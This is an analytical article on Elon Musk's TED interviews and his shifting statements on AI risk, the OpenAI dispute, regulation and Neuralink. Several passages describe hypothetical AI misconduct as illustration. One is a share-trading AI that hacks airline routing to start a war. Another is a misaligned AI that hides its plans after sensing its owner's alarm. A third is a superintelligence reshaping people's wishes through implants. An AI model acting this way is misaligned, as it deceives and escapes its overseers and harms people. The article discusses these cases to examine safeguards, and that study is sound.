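# Elon Musk's TED interviews with Chris Anderson and what he said in them about AI risk

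## Musk's AI warnings before 2017 and what he said at TED2017

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has given four interviews to Chris Anderson, the head of TED, which holds conferences and publishes the talks online. Three took place on stage, in 2013, 2017 and 2022. Anderson filmed the other at Tesla's Texas Gigafactory on 6 April 2022 (the factory interview), eight days before the last stage interview (the live TED2022 interview). Most TED speakers give a prepared talk alone, but Musk answered Anderson's questions and explained videos and pictures that Anderson showed, so Anderson largely chose the subjects. The first interview, published by TED as *The mind behind Tesla, SpaceX, SolarCity* (2013), covered electric cars, leased solar panels and reusable rockets. The transcript at The Singju Post contains no mention of AI.

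The interviews contain less about AI danger than Musk's reputation suggests. In the TED2017 interview on 28 April 2017, Anderson gave the subject one sentence and Musk did not take it up. Musk made his substantive remarks about it five years later, in the factory interview.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Musk more often speaks of digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many who see such a risk in AI worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Neuralink, which Musk co-founded, makes a brain-machine interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer.

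### The warnings of 2014 to 2016

Musk began voicing worry about AI publicly in 2014. In June, according to The Conversation, he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on what's going on". On 3 August he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also reprints a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that humans are not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but called this outcome "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

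Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October 2014 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in answer to a question from the audience (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He hedged it, saying that if he had to guess at the "biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, although Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) described him as speaking "in no uncertain terms". The comparison that made headlines is in the longer quotation from CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk whose advisory board Musk had joined some months before. He likened people building AI to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon he summons. "Doesn't work out," Musk added. He also said he was coming round to some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international.

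Musk sounded milder a year later, in a conversation with the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson on 7 October 2015, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future* (2015). He recalled that as a student he had picked out five things likely to shape humanity's future: the internet, sustainable energy, life on more than one planet, genetics and AI. The first three looked almost certain to do good, but genetics and AI looked "a little more dodgy", a double-edged sword where "you're not sure which edge is the worst".

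Musk believed AI was accelerating and suggested testing this informally by watching whether your own predictions move nearer or further off each year. His forecast for self-driving cars had shrunk from ten years to five, then to three or less. This test measures the forecaster's confidence, which can grow much faster than the technology improves. When Jurvetson asked what excited Musk about the future, he remarked in passing that AI might scare him as well. Musk didn't respond to that remark and talked about Mars, sustainable energy and brain-computer interfaces.

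*Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016) contains a fuller statement of Musk's views. The interviewer, Sam Altman, was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and had founded OpenAI with Musk and others. He described OpenAI in the interview as a six-month-old company. Musk told him that AI was "the most pressing item" anyone could work on. The danger he described differed somewhat from the "demon" he had warned of in 2014. He feared that somebody would use AI badly, or that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency would steal it from a well-meaning owner. He did not expect AI to act on its own at first. His remedy was "democratization of AI technology", so that no one company or small group controls the most advanced systems.

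Giving many people access to AI helps if the danger is one owner with too much power, but it may well make matters worse if the danger is a system that its owners cannot control. Musk thought wide access had to be combined with a fast link between brain and computer, which is the idea behind Neuralink.

### OpenAI: why he joined and why he left

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Musk told Altman that the reason for creating it was to keep AI from being controlled by a few. In 2026 he gave a more personal reason, testifying that a dispute with Google co-founder Larry Page had spurred him (Quartz, 2026). The two reasons are related because Google owned DeepMind, then a leading AI laboratory. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk put the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10 percent. Fortune (2023) reported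 that Musk has also said his friendship with Page ended over OpenAI, mainly over the recruitment of the researcher Ilya Sutskever.

Musk mainly contributed money to OpenAI, about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017 according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). He also gave time, telling Altman in the 2016 interview that he spent half a day at OpenAI most weeks.

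Musk's reason for leaving OpenAI's board in February 2018 is disputed. OpenAI announced at the time that he would continue to donate and advise, and that his departure would remove a future conflict of interest as Tesla did more AI work. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported the conflict of interest as the reason.

OpenAI gave a harsher account of Musk's departure in December 2024, when he was suing it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. It said both sides agreed in the summer of 2017 that the work needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the chief executive job that autumn, and the others refused. In January 2018, by the same account, he told them OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, and he resigned a month later. Altman testified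 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

Musk concedes much of this. According to Ortutay, he testified that he at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but expected new shareholders to dilute his control over time, as had happened at Tesla. He said he had lost confidence that Altman would keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He told the court he had been open to a small for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". OpenAI answers that he never gave any assurance that he would give up his board majority.

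The two sides agree that Musk asked for control but disagree about how long he meant to keep it. OpenAI gave its account as a litigant, though it included emails and messages from the period. The conflict with Tesla may have been real, but it looks like a partial explanation at best, because a fight over control had come just before. The trial did not settle the question. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors made no finding on the merits, and Musk promised to appeal (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

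### The TED2017 interview

When Musk walked on stage in Vancouver on 28 April 2017, he sat on OpenAI's board and was still giving it money. *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk's 'Boring' TED Talk* (Bronner, 2017) prints the full text of the interview, which opened with tunnels. Musk had just started The Boring Company to dig a network of them under Los Angeles, where electric sleds would carry cars at about 200 kilometers an hour. A recent subway extension there had cost roughly a billion dollars a mile, and he wanted to cut that at least tenfold. He said that halving the tunnel's diameter would cut its cross-section, and therefore its cost, by a factor of four. A machine that dug and reinforced the wall at the same time would double the speed, and more power would at least double it again. He said he spent "2 or 3 percent" of his time on this. If he was still giving OpenAI half a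 day most weeks, he was spending more time on it than on the tunnels, but nobody mentioned OpenAI in the interview.

Musk and Anderson then discussed self-driving cars. The only AI that Musk described in any detail was the neural network that lets a Tesla interpret its camera images. He expected a car to cross the United States without human help by the end of the year. Anderson raised the danger that drivers might trust the system too early and cause a horrible accident. Musk treated this as a matter of probability. He said that no system would be perfect, and that the important question was how much better than a human driver the car must be before people can rely on it.

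The conversation moved on to an electric truck, glass roof tiles with hidden solar cells, and batteries. Musk thought that about a hundred plants the size of Tesla's Gigafactory would be enough to move the world off fossil fuels. Anderson asked one political question, about Musk's seats on two of President Trump's advisory councils, and then turned to rockets and Mars.

Musk gave his most general reasoning of the interview when asked why anyone should build a city on Mars while there is so much to fix on Earth. He described the future as "a branching stream of probabilities" that people's actions can shift. He argued that sustainable energy will arrive eventually because the alternative runs out, so Tesla's value is in how many years sooner it makes that happen. Progress in spaceflight, he argued, is not guaranteed. Egypt forgot how to build pyramids and Rome forgot how to build aqueducts,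 and the United States, which had landed people on the Moon, could no longer put anyone in orbit by 2017. Musk did not mention AI risk here, though it would have fit easily into this reasoning as another branch that people could make less likely.

Anderson brought up AI while summing up. He had noticed that Musk's projects tend to pair a service to humanity with something exciting, such as sustainable energy with fast cars, or solar power with handsome roofs. He then mentioned Musk's "newest thing", which he said they had no time to discuss. Anderson said Musk wanted to "save humanity from bad AI" and so was going to build a brain-machine interface that would give everyone "infinite memory and telepathy". In his next sentence, Anderson returned to the subject of Mars.

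Musk replied that people underrate beauty and inspiration. He said he was not "trying to be anyone's savior" and was only trying to think about the future "and not be sad". Anderson then closed the interview.

Musk was answering a remark about his motives in general, in which AI was one example among several, and Anderson had just told him that time was up. His answer therefore shouldn't be read as backing away from his warnings, though nothing he said amounts to a warning either. A viewer who knew Musk only from this interview would have learned from Anderson, and not from Musk himself, that he had some project to do with bad AI. The press had other things to report. *Elon Musk Just Released a Boring Video* (Trautwein, 2017) led that same afternoon with the tunnels.

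### The speech to the governors

Musk gave the explicit warning in July 2017, at a meeting of more than thirty US state governors. Here too someone else raised the subject, but Musk responded quite differently. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, the interviewer asked whether robots would take people's jobs. Musk set jobs aside for the moment and said that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people "should be really concerned about it". He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

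Musk argued that governments should regulate AI before it causes harm. They normally regulate an industry only after bad things happen and the public protests, and it then takes years to set up an agency over the companies' objections. He thought this was tolerable with cars, drugs or aircraft, whose failures hurt some people but don't destroy society, but that with AI it would be too late. He also didn't expect companies to hold back by themselves, since any firm that slows down expects a rival to crush it. Only a regulator, he argued, could tell all of them at once to pause until the work is safe. Yet earlier in the same session he had complained that regulations are "immortal" and pile up long after they have stopped making sense.

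John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked what governors should do, and Musk responded with an example of the danger that he stressed was hypothetical. Someone tells an AI to maximize the value of a portfolio of shares. The AI buys defense stocks, bets against consumer companies and then starts a war by hacking an airline's routing system to send a passenger jet over a conflict zone and tipping off the forces below that an enemy plane is coming. The AI follows its instructions but causes a result nobody intended, so this is an alignment failure, much closer to the "demon" Musk warned of in 2014 than to the thieves and dictators he warned of in 2016.

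Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent his time in office removing regulations, was not persuaded and asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond "slow down". He said that if lawmakers had heard only that someone had found an invisible, odorless, explosive gas, they would have banned it, and there would be no natural gas. Musk answered that an agency's first job would be to "gain insight" into what the companies were doing, and that rules would follow once it understood. This partly answers Ducey's objection, because the agency would gather information before restricting anything. Musk did not address the harder part, which is what a company would have to show before a regulator let it proceed.

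He also dismissed the worry that AI firms would leave for China, arguing that Boeing never had. But a national rule can also fail because it doesn't reach rivals already working in other countries, and Musk had such a rival in mind that month. On 21 July, he emailed his OpenAI co-founders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." OpenAI later published the email.

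## The 2022 interviews: the dangers Musk named and the safeguards he proposed

On 6 April 2022, the day before Tesla's opening party for its Texas factory, Anderson filmed a long conversation with Musk there as a backup, according to Tesla North's *Watch Elon Musk’s TED Interview from Giga Texas* (2022). Anderson could not be sure that Musk would make it to TED's Vancouver conference later that month. Musk did come, and on 14 April Anderson showed the audience a clip of the factory interview before interviewing him live at TED2022. TED released the full factory interview three days later.

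The clip ran for about ten minutes, judging by the chapter times in TED's *Elon Musk talks Twitter, Tesla and how his brain works* (2022). It covered self-driving cars, Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, a safety feature that nobody can alter remotely, and how robots will affect jobs and prices, according to the summary in Coconote's *Elon Musk Interview at Tesla's Gigafactory* (2024). In the full version, Musk calls for an AI regulator straight after discussing the safety feature, so the clip may have included that call. His remark about superintelligence comes after the passage on abundance that seems to have ended the clip, so the people in the hall probably did not hear it.

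### The self-driving forecasts

Anderson discussed Musk's record as a forecaster before turning to AI. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Elon Musk's Optimistic Vision for Future Technologies*, he began with a forecast that proved right. In 2014, when Tesla sold 60,000 cars, Musk forecast half a million a year by 2020, and Tesla made about 510,000. But the driverless trip from Los Angeles to New York that Musk had forecast for 2017 had still not happened. "I don't want to blow your mind, but I'm not always right," Musk replied.

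Musk explained that self-driving has many false dawns. Progress with any one method is fast at first and then levels off. While progress is fast, a team thinks it has nearly finished, but then it reaches the method's limit and has to change its method before progress speeds up again. Musk said he had been slow to see why this happens. People built the roads for eyes and brains, so a computer that drives on them needs good vision and what he called "real-world AI", the ability to make sense of ordinary surroundings.

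Musk thought Tesla now had the right method. The early software had interpreted single images, which are often ambiguous. The new software combined all eight of the car's cameras into one video and kept a short memory, so it could predict that a pedestrian who had walked behind a truck would come out on the other side. To train it, people had to mark the cars, lane lines and free road in each clip, and at first ten seconds of video took them several hours. Tesla then wrote software to do the marking, and people only corrected it. Because of this progress, Musk made a new forecast that the car would be safer than the average human driver before the end of 2022. "I think this is the year," he said, though he acknowledged that he and Anderson might be talking again a year later without Tesla having achieved it.

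Tesla missed that date too. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Musk hoped to launch unsupervised driving in Austin by June. Tesla started a small taxi service there in June, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Around the turn of 2026, about eight years after the date Musk gave Anderson, drivers reported the first coast-to-coast trips on which they never had to take over, though they still sat at the wheel.

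In 2015, Musk had already predicted that self-driving cars were three years away or less. He has forecast factory output well but the arrival of reliable software badly, so any date he gives for superintelligence deserves some skepticism. He also had reasons to give an early date for self-driving. Tesla was charging customers $12,000 for the upgrade, and he told Anderson that he sets the most aggressive deadlines he can inside his companies because work expands to fill the time allowed.

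The missed dates are much weaker evidence against the warnings themselves. Musk gave no date for superintelligence in the factory interview, and whether such a system would be dangerous is a separate question from when someone will build it. Cars are also an unusual case, because a car must handle nearly every rare event on the road before its passengers can safely sleep, whereas an AI system could do great harm while still failing at many tasks.

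### The stop chip and the regulator

Musk told Anderson that a self-driving car is "a robot on four wheels", so a company that solves real-world AI for cars can use the same AI in a robot with legs. He expected an Optimus prototype within the year and useful work from it within about two years. In less than ten years, he expected people to be able to buy their parents a robot for Christmas for less than the price of a car. Anderson imagined one bringing grandma a cup of tea. Musk agreed, then said that "we need to be careful that this doesn't become a dystopian situation", and proposed two safeguards.

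The first safeguard Musk proposed was a chip in the robot that nobody can update over the air. It would hold a permanent instruction to stop the robot if anyone says "stop, stop, stop". Tesla sends new software to its cars over the internet, and if it maintained robots the same way, an intruder who got into that channel could turn a robot against the family that owned it. A faulty update could also disable the stop command in every robot at once. A fixed chip guards against both, provided it can recognize the words and cut power to the motors without help from the main computer. Otherwise, corrupted software could fail to pass the command on. Musk didn't discuss this requirement. The chip also depends on somebody being in the room, awake, and aware that something is wrong.

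The chip would do nothing about a superintelligence outside the robot. In the example Musk gave the governors, a share-trading AI started a war without a robot, and nobody was in a position to tell it to stop. The chip is well worth having, like the emergency stop button on a factory machine, and Musk presented it as a product safety feature rather than an answer to the larger danger.

His second safeguard was a regulatory agency for AI. He said he had asked for one for many years and that, though he did not love being regulated, he thought it important for public safety. He did not say which country would set it up, what powers it would have or what it would do, and did not mention even the fact-finding he had described to the governors. Anderson said, "Let's come back to that," but they never do in the published version. TED may have cut a later discussion, since the summary of the Vancouver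 session gives the full conversation as 80 minutes and Tesla North described the released video only as over an hour long.

### Jobs, abundance and superintelligence

Anderson then raised the concern that some jobs would disappear quickly if an employer who pays a worker $30,000 or $40,000 a year could buy a robot once for $25,000 that works longer hours. Musk said he "wouldn't worry" about that. He thought there was already a massive labor shortage and expected it to continue. He also thought robots would make goods and services so cheap that the only scarcity left would be scarcity people chose to create.

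These two answers are in some tension. If robots are as cheap and able as Musk expects, employers will use them to fill the shortage, and after that the robots will compete with people for jobs. Abundance could still make everyone better off, but only if people without wages have some other claim on what the robots produce. Musk said the abundance would be "for everyone" but did not explain how.

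Anderson asked what he was most worried about going wrong. Musk talked about abundance again, then guessed that the danger would be AGI or digital superintelligence that "decouples from a collective human will" and goes in a direction people don't like. This is the clearest statement of AI risk in any of the four interviews. It describes a failure of alignment, like the "demon" of 2014, but he didn't say how likely it was or how it would happen. The phrase also implies that humanity has a single will, which is doubtful when governments and companies want different things from AI. Musk immediately offered Neuralink as a partial remedy and later said that its long-term aim was to address the "civilizational risk of AI".

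Anderson then joked that people would need a plan B if AI were to take down Earth, and turned the conversation from AI to rockets. Musk's own reasons for settling Mars were a giant meteor, supervolcanoes, extreme climate change, a third world war or "any one of a number of reasons". Near the end he said he felt relatively optimistic but saw some big risks, and named population collapse, climate and the need to live on more than one planet. He began to say "We need to address the", broke off, and finished with a general appeal to act on existential risks. He may well have had AI in mind, since a few minutes earlier he had said that Neuralink was meant to help with "existential risk with AI". Still, he called population collapse "a really big deal" and did not list AI, which in 2016 he had called the most pressing item anyone could work on.

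### The live interview

News of Musk's bid for Twitter broke hours before he went on stage on 14 April, and the bid took up much of the conversation. The rest covered Tesla's near-bankruptcy, manufacturing, batteries, his childhood and how his mind works. None of TED's chapters for the live part concerns AI risk or OpenAI. According to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022), AI came up in passing at the close, when Anderson asked whether Musk believed he was helping to deliver an exciting future that included AI. Musk answered that he was trying his hardest and that he loved humanity.

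Musk said on stage that it could be dangerous for a "black-box algorithm" to promote some Twitter posts and bury others, and he proposed publishing the code. Out of context, the remark could pass for a warning about AI. *‘Let the tweet exist’* (Vanian, 2022) also discusses how Twitter promotes and buries posts.

### From the pause letter to xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier that month, and he announced it publicly in July. Critics suspected that he wanted his rivals to pause so that he could catch up. The dates fit that suspicion, but he had told the governors much the same in 2017, when he sat on OpenAI's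 board and had no competing laboratory.

His support for a California bill, SB 1047, is better evidence that he meant it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. It would have applied to xAI, and OpenAI opposed it. In August 2024 Musk said that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

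Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026, but he still accuses the company of abandoning its original mission. In July 2026 he said that he had donated to a nonprofit that was meant to be open source, and that it had become a closed-source company worth $800 billion, "the exact opposite" of what he had paid for.

xAI's own record is hard to square with his warnings. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler on X, as Twitter is now called, and the company apologized. That same week it released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it for this. Musk was also saying by then that he would want to be there to see what AI does even if it proves bad for humanity, as reported by Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. Around the turn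 of 2026 users had Grok make sexualized images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. None of this involved superintelligence. But these were easy failures to foresee, and a company that does not prevent them gives little reason to trust it with harder ones.

### What he said in 2026

In July 2026, The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, questioned Musk about his change of tone. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees are not in control now. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of the pause letter, he said he had been "one of many signatories". She also reminded him that he had recently put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He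 said only that the risk was "not zero", and when she pressed him on the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He had decided to look on the bright side. If there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance.

To reduce the risk, Musk proposed that the heads of the leading laboratories speak every few weeks and that each laboratory give its competitors a week or two to test any much stronger model before releasing it. If the competitors found something dangerous and the developer did nothing, they would tell the government, which could then limit the release. Musk would include the Chinese companies. He argued that officials without deep technical knowledge cannot judge a model, but rivals can, and they have every incentive to point out each other's faults. As an example, he said that Amazon found the cybersecurity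 risks of Anthropic's model Mythos and called the White House. He compared the scheme to film ratings, which the film industry runs itself.

This nearly reverses what he told the governors. He had wanted a regulator because of competition, but now he expected competition to keep the companies honest, with government getting involved last. The new scheme would be quick to set up, and Musk is right that rivals would look hard for faults. But they might exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or go easy on one another in return for the same treatment. Testing before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. And a film board does little damage when it gets a rating wrong, while Musk has described mistakes with AI as much more harmful.

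xAI had not joined the weaker arrangement that already existed. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, noted that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, though not their unreleased models. Musk's company is not a member.

In September, according to Axios, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Musk can consistently want a slowdown that the main competitors accept while thinking it useless for one man to press a stop button. But in July he had said that a stop was probably undesirable as well as impossible, which is harder to reconcile with his position in September.

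The charge that Musk is inconsistent about AI is now familiar. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体, introducing an October interview with him titled *马斯克最新访谈*, noted the irony that a man so wary of AI had helped speed it up. Musk admitted this to The Economist, saying that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI, and that "my actions have really accelerated AI", which he had not intended.

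He defended himself at more length to his biographer Walter Isaacson in a podcast of 20 October, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He said he had never denied that AI might threaten human survival. But he argued that no individual can stop a worldwide race, so the choice is between watching and taking part, and someone who takes part may be able to correct the models from the inside. The argument is reasonable, and other founders of AI laboratories have made it too, but it justifies xAI only if xAI is safer than its competitors or makes them safer, and its record so far suggests otherwise.

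Musk's proposed correction is to make an AI that seeks the truth as far as it can and is curious about the universe, because he expects such an AI to find humanity worth keeping. He told Isaacson that forcing a model to accept contradictory things as true would drive it mad, and gave the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the voyage from them, and it satisfies both by killing them. Honesty might have saved that crew, but it would not have helped against the share-trading AI in Musk's own example, which had a single clear instruction and understood the world very well.

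## Neuralink as a response to AI: the argument and its test

Musk's hopes for a truth-seeking AI came later. In the factory interview, the remedy he offered for a superintelligence that "decouples" from human will was Neuralink's brain-machine interface. He explained it in pieces over several minutes, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People already extend their minds with phones and computers, so in a sense they are already cyborgs.
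2. The link between people and these machines is slow. Thumbs on a phone pass about 10 bits per second, or 100 at best, while computers exchange gigabits, or billions of bits.
3. A brain implant could make the link much faster.
4. A faster link would tie digital intelligence more closely to human will.
5. Therefore, superintelligence would be less likely to go its own way.

In Coconote's automatic transcript, Musk wants to couple the "human world" to digital intelligence. This is almost certainly a transcription error for "human will", the phrase he had used moments before.

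Musk illustrated the idea with a simplified picture of the brain in which the limbic system supplies urges, the cortex does the thinking, and phones and computers form a third layer outside the skull. He said he had never met anyone who wanted to delete either of the first two layers, and that people are attached to their phones as well. In his view, the third layer is separate mainly because its connection to the brain is slow.

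Nearly all of this dates from Neuralink's public launch in 2017, when Musk explained the company to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He had already called thumbs "meat sticks" and the link a "tiny straw". He also gave Urban a reason he left out in 2022. If talking to people is too slow, he said, the AI will go ahead by itself, and the more separate it is from people, "the more likely it is to turn on us".

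In a 2018 interview with Axios, Musk emphasized a different danger, that governments and large corporations would have a monopoly on intelligence. He still wanted "symbiosis" with AI, but now to achieve a "democratization of intelligence". He had told Altman something similar in 2016. In the factory interview, however, he was worried about an AI that nobody controls, and an implant might do little about that.

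Anderson immediately objected that wiring people directly to AI might give them its powers, but didn't seem to stop those powers from turning "ugly in an unintended way". Musk agreed that this was a risk and said he had no certain answer. Urban had raised a related doubt in 2017, pointing out that people with implants would still think far more slowly than computers. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". He has never presented connecting people to AI as a complete solution, so the fair question is how much it would help.

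### Where the bottleneck is

The difference in speed is enormous. One megabyte is 8 million bits, enough to store a long novel as plain text. Sending that much data takes a little over nine days at 10 bits per second, about 22 hours at 100 bits per second, and 8 milliseconds at one gigabit per second.

The nine-day figure is somewhat misleading because a text file uses 8 bits for each character, while English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. A typist working at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, could copy the novel in about 28 hours. Computers can compress text too, so they are still a hundred million times faster. But information is the right measure for judging whether fingers limit how fast people communicate.

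In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the rate at which people process information in a wide range of activities and argue that the limit is in the brain. Typing comes to about 10 bits per second, and speaking at the recommended pace for a presentation to about 13. If slow fingers were the main problem, people should process information much faster in tasks that need hardly any movement. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it, then turn it from memory. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study the cube, which has roughly 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information, so he took it in at about 12 bits per second. Such competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be odd if their hands were the bottleneck.

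Memorizing for a contest is a special skill, and having to store the pattern might slow the competitors down. Zheng and Meister checked this with people who memorize packs of cards and must wait five minutes before recalling them. The 2018 record holder still took in about 18 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister call the belief that the mind runs much faster than the mouth "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second even through an implant, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. That figure may be too low, since their own table includes estimates of 39 bits per second for speech and up to 50 for recognizing objects. An implant might therefore be several times faster than typing with thumbs. But Musk told Urban that it should be faster "by many orders of magnitude", and no rate in the table is close to that. Even Urban's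 essay included a chart by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf, who put thinking at 30 bits per second. Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants, also puts the bottleneck below 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

Musk's best reply, which he gave to Urban, is that language compresses thought and loses much of it. For example, he could picture a bouquet of flowers clearly but would need many words to describe it even roughly. If an implant could send the picture itself, we could learn little about what it could do from typing and speaking rates.

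Zheng and Meister doubt that people's picture of a scene is as rich as it feels. The eyes pick up fine detail only near the center of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can recall surprisingly little of the table. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the count leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The conscious figure seems more relevant here, because coupling is supposed to transmit human will, and reflexes aren't instructions people would want an AI to follow.

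Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more open to Musk's argument. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and Jiang treats its size as an open question. But he expects the gains to shrink as implants improve. An implant may pick up a word that a person is only considering, or a movement they are about to cancel. The person still has to select and confirm what they want to express, which takes time however many electrodes there are. A volunteer with healthy hands and a healthy voice who could reliably communicate through an implant at even a few hundred bits per second would be strong evidence for Musk's argument.

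Nick Bostrom had questioned the value of sending more data into the brain in *Superintelligence*, the book Musk recommended in 2014. He wrote that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the brain works to interpret them. More data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too. He argued that a device that did all of that would be an artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be inside a skull. Bostrom also thought that healthy people would need a very large benefit to accept the risks of infection and bleeding, and that a screen and a keyboard already give them most of what an implant would offer.

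Bostrom was asking whether implants could produce superintelligence, not whether they could make it safer, so his argument does not directly refute coupling. But it does suggest that people with implants would still fall behind AI. Musk seems to accept this. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, he said that most of our intelligence will be digital and will "hopefully bring us along for the ride".

### Communication and control

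Neuralink is mainly working on a problem of communication. Even if an implant made people a thousand times faster at communicating, they could still lose control of the AI, because talking to a system quickly doesn't by itself give them a say in what it is trying to achieve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell refers to the problem of control in the subtitle of his book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

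With a gigabit implant, the owner of the share-trading AI in Musk's example to the governors could have sent the instruction sooner, but the AI could still have started the same war. The problem was that the instruction left out everything the owner took for granted, such as not getting people killed. A very slow link is enough when a machine already understands and shares a person's aims. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralyzed person who wants a drink and says "Siri: sip beer" to a robotic exoskeleton, which works out the movements by itself.

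A defender of coupling could answer that the owner would have noticed the plan and objected. This is probably the best argument for a direct link. People often feel that something is wrong before they can explain it, and Jiang lists error signals and emotions among the things better implants could detect. An AI that detected its owner's alarm might stop before the passenger jet took off, and an AI that had learned from years of such reactions might understand human wishes much better than one that had only read text.

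But this works only if the AI shows its owner the plan, the owner can follow it, and the AI treats the owner's alarm as a reason to stop. An AI with the wrong goal could treat that alarm as an obstacle and hide the next plan. So the implant could give a well-designed AI better information, but making the AI act on it would still require solving the alignment problem. A flash of anger or fear is also a poor guide to what a person wants on reflection, which matters if the AI acts within milliseconds.

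Musk answers the question of control by describing the brain as a set of layers. He told Fridman that the limbic system steers the cortex despite being much less intelligent, and that a digital layer might coexist with both just as peacefully. The comparison shows that a simple system can direct a much more intelligent one. However, the limbic system and the cortex evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, while an AI in a data center would keep running after its user died.

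Musk's favorite example of this steering also weakens his argument. He joked to Fridman that the human cortex has put a "stupendous" amount of thought into sex without procreation, because it keeps the limbic system happy. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but clever people found ways to satisfy it without having any. A digital layer that served our urges in the same way might keep us very content while defeating the purpose of those urges. People who work on alignment fear something similar, a capable system that satisfies the signal it receives but misses the purpose behind it.

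A fast link would also let people and machines influence each other. Urban warned that a hacker with access to someone's implant might change the person's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. A superintelligence would presumably be better at this than any hacker. If it changed what people wanted to match its own goals, the coupling of human will to digital intelligence would look like a success.

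Coupling also wouldn't restrain an AI that isn't connected to a person. A company that let its AI act alone would have a faster product than one whose AI waited for a person to approve each step, and Musk himself has argued that companies don't slow down voluntarily. A researcher interviewed for the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* doubted that everything could run through people, because humans "aren't very good at high bandwidth input/output". He described a more modest arrangement in which computers report what matters for the large decisions and people give the commands, which they can do with a screen.

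Musk replied in 2017 that there would be safety in numbers. He imagined billions of people, each joined to an AI, making decisions about the future together. If everyone came from Krypton, he told Urban, a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be much less of a threat. According to Horgan's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch has also suggested implants as a way to keep up with machines. Spreading power widely is a sensible precaution against a dictator or a monopoly, at least if defending is not much harder than attacking. But the protection comes from access to powerful AI, which people can get through a phone. If Musk is right that phones have already made us cyborgs, surgery adds only speed, and research on human data rates suggests the gain may be small.

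### The implants so far

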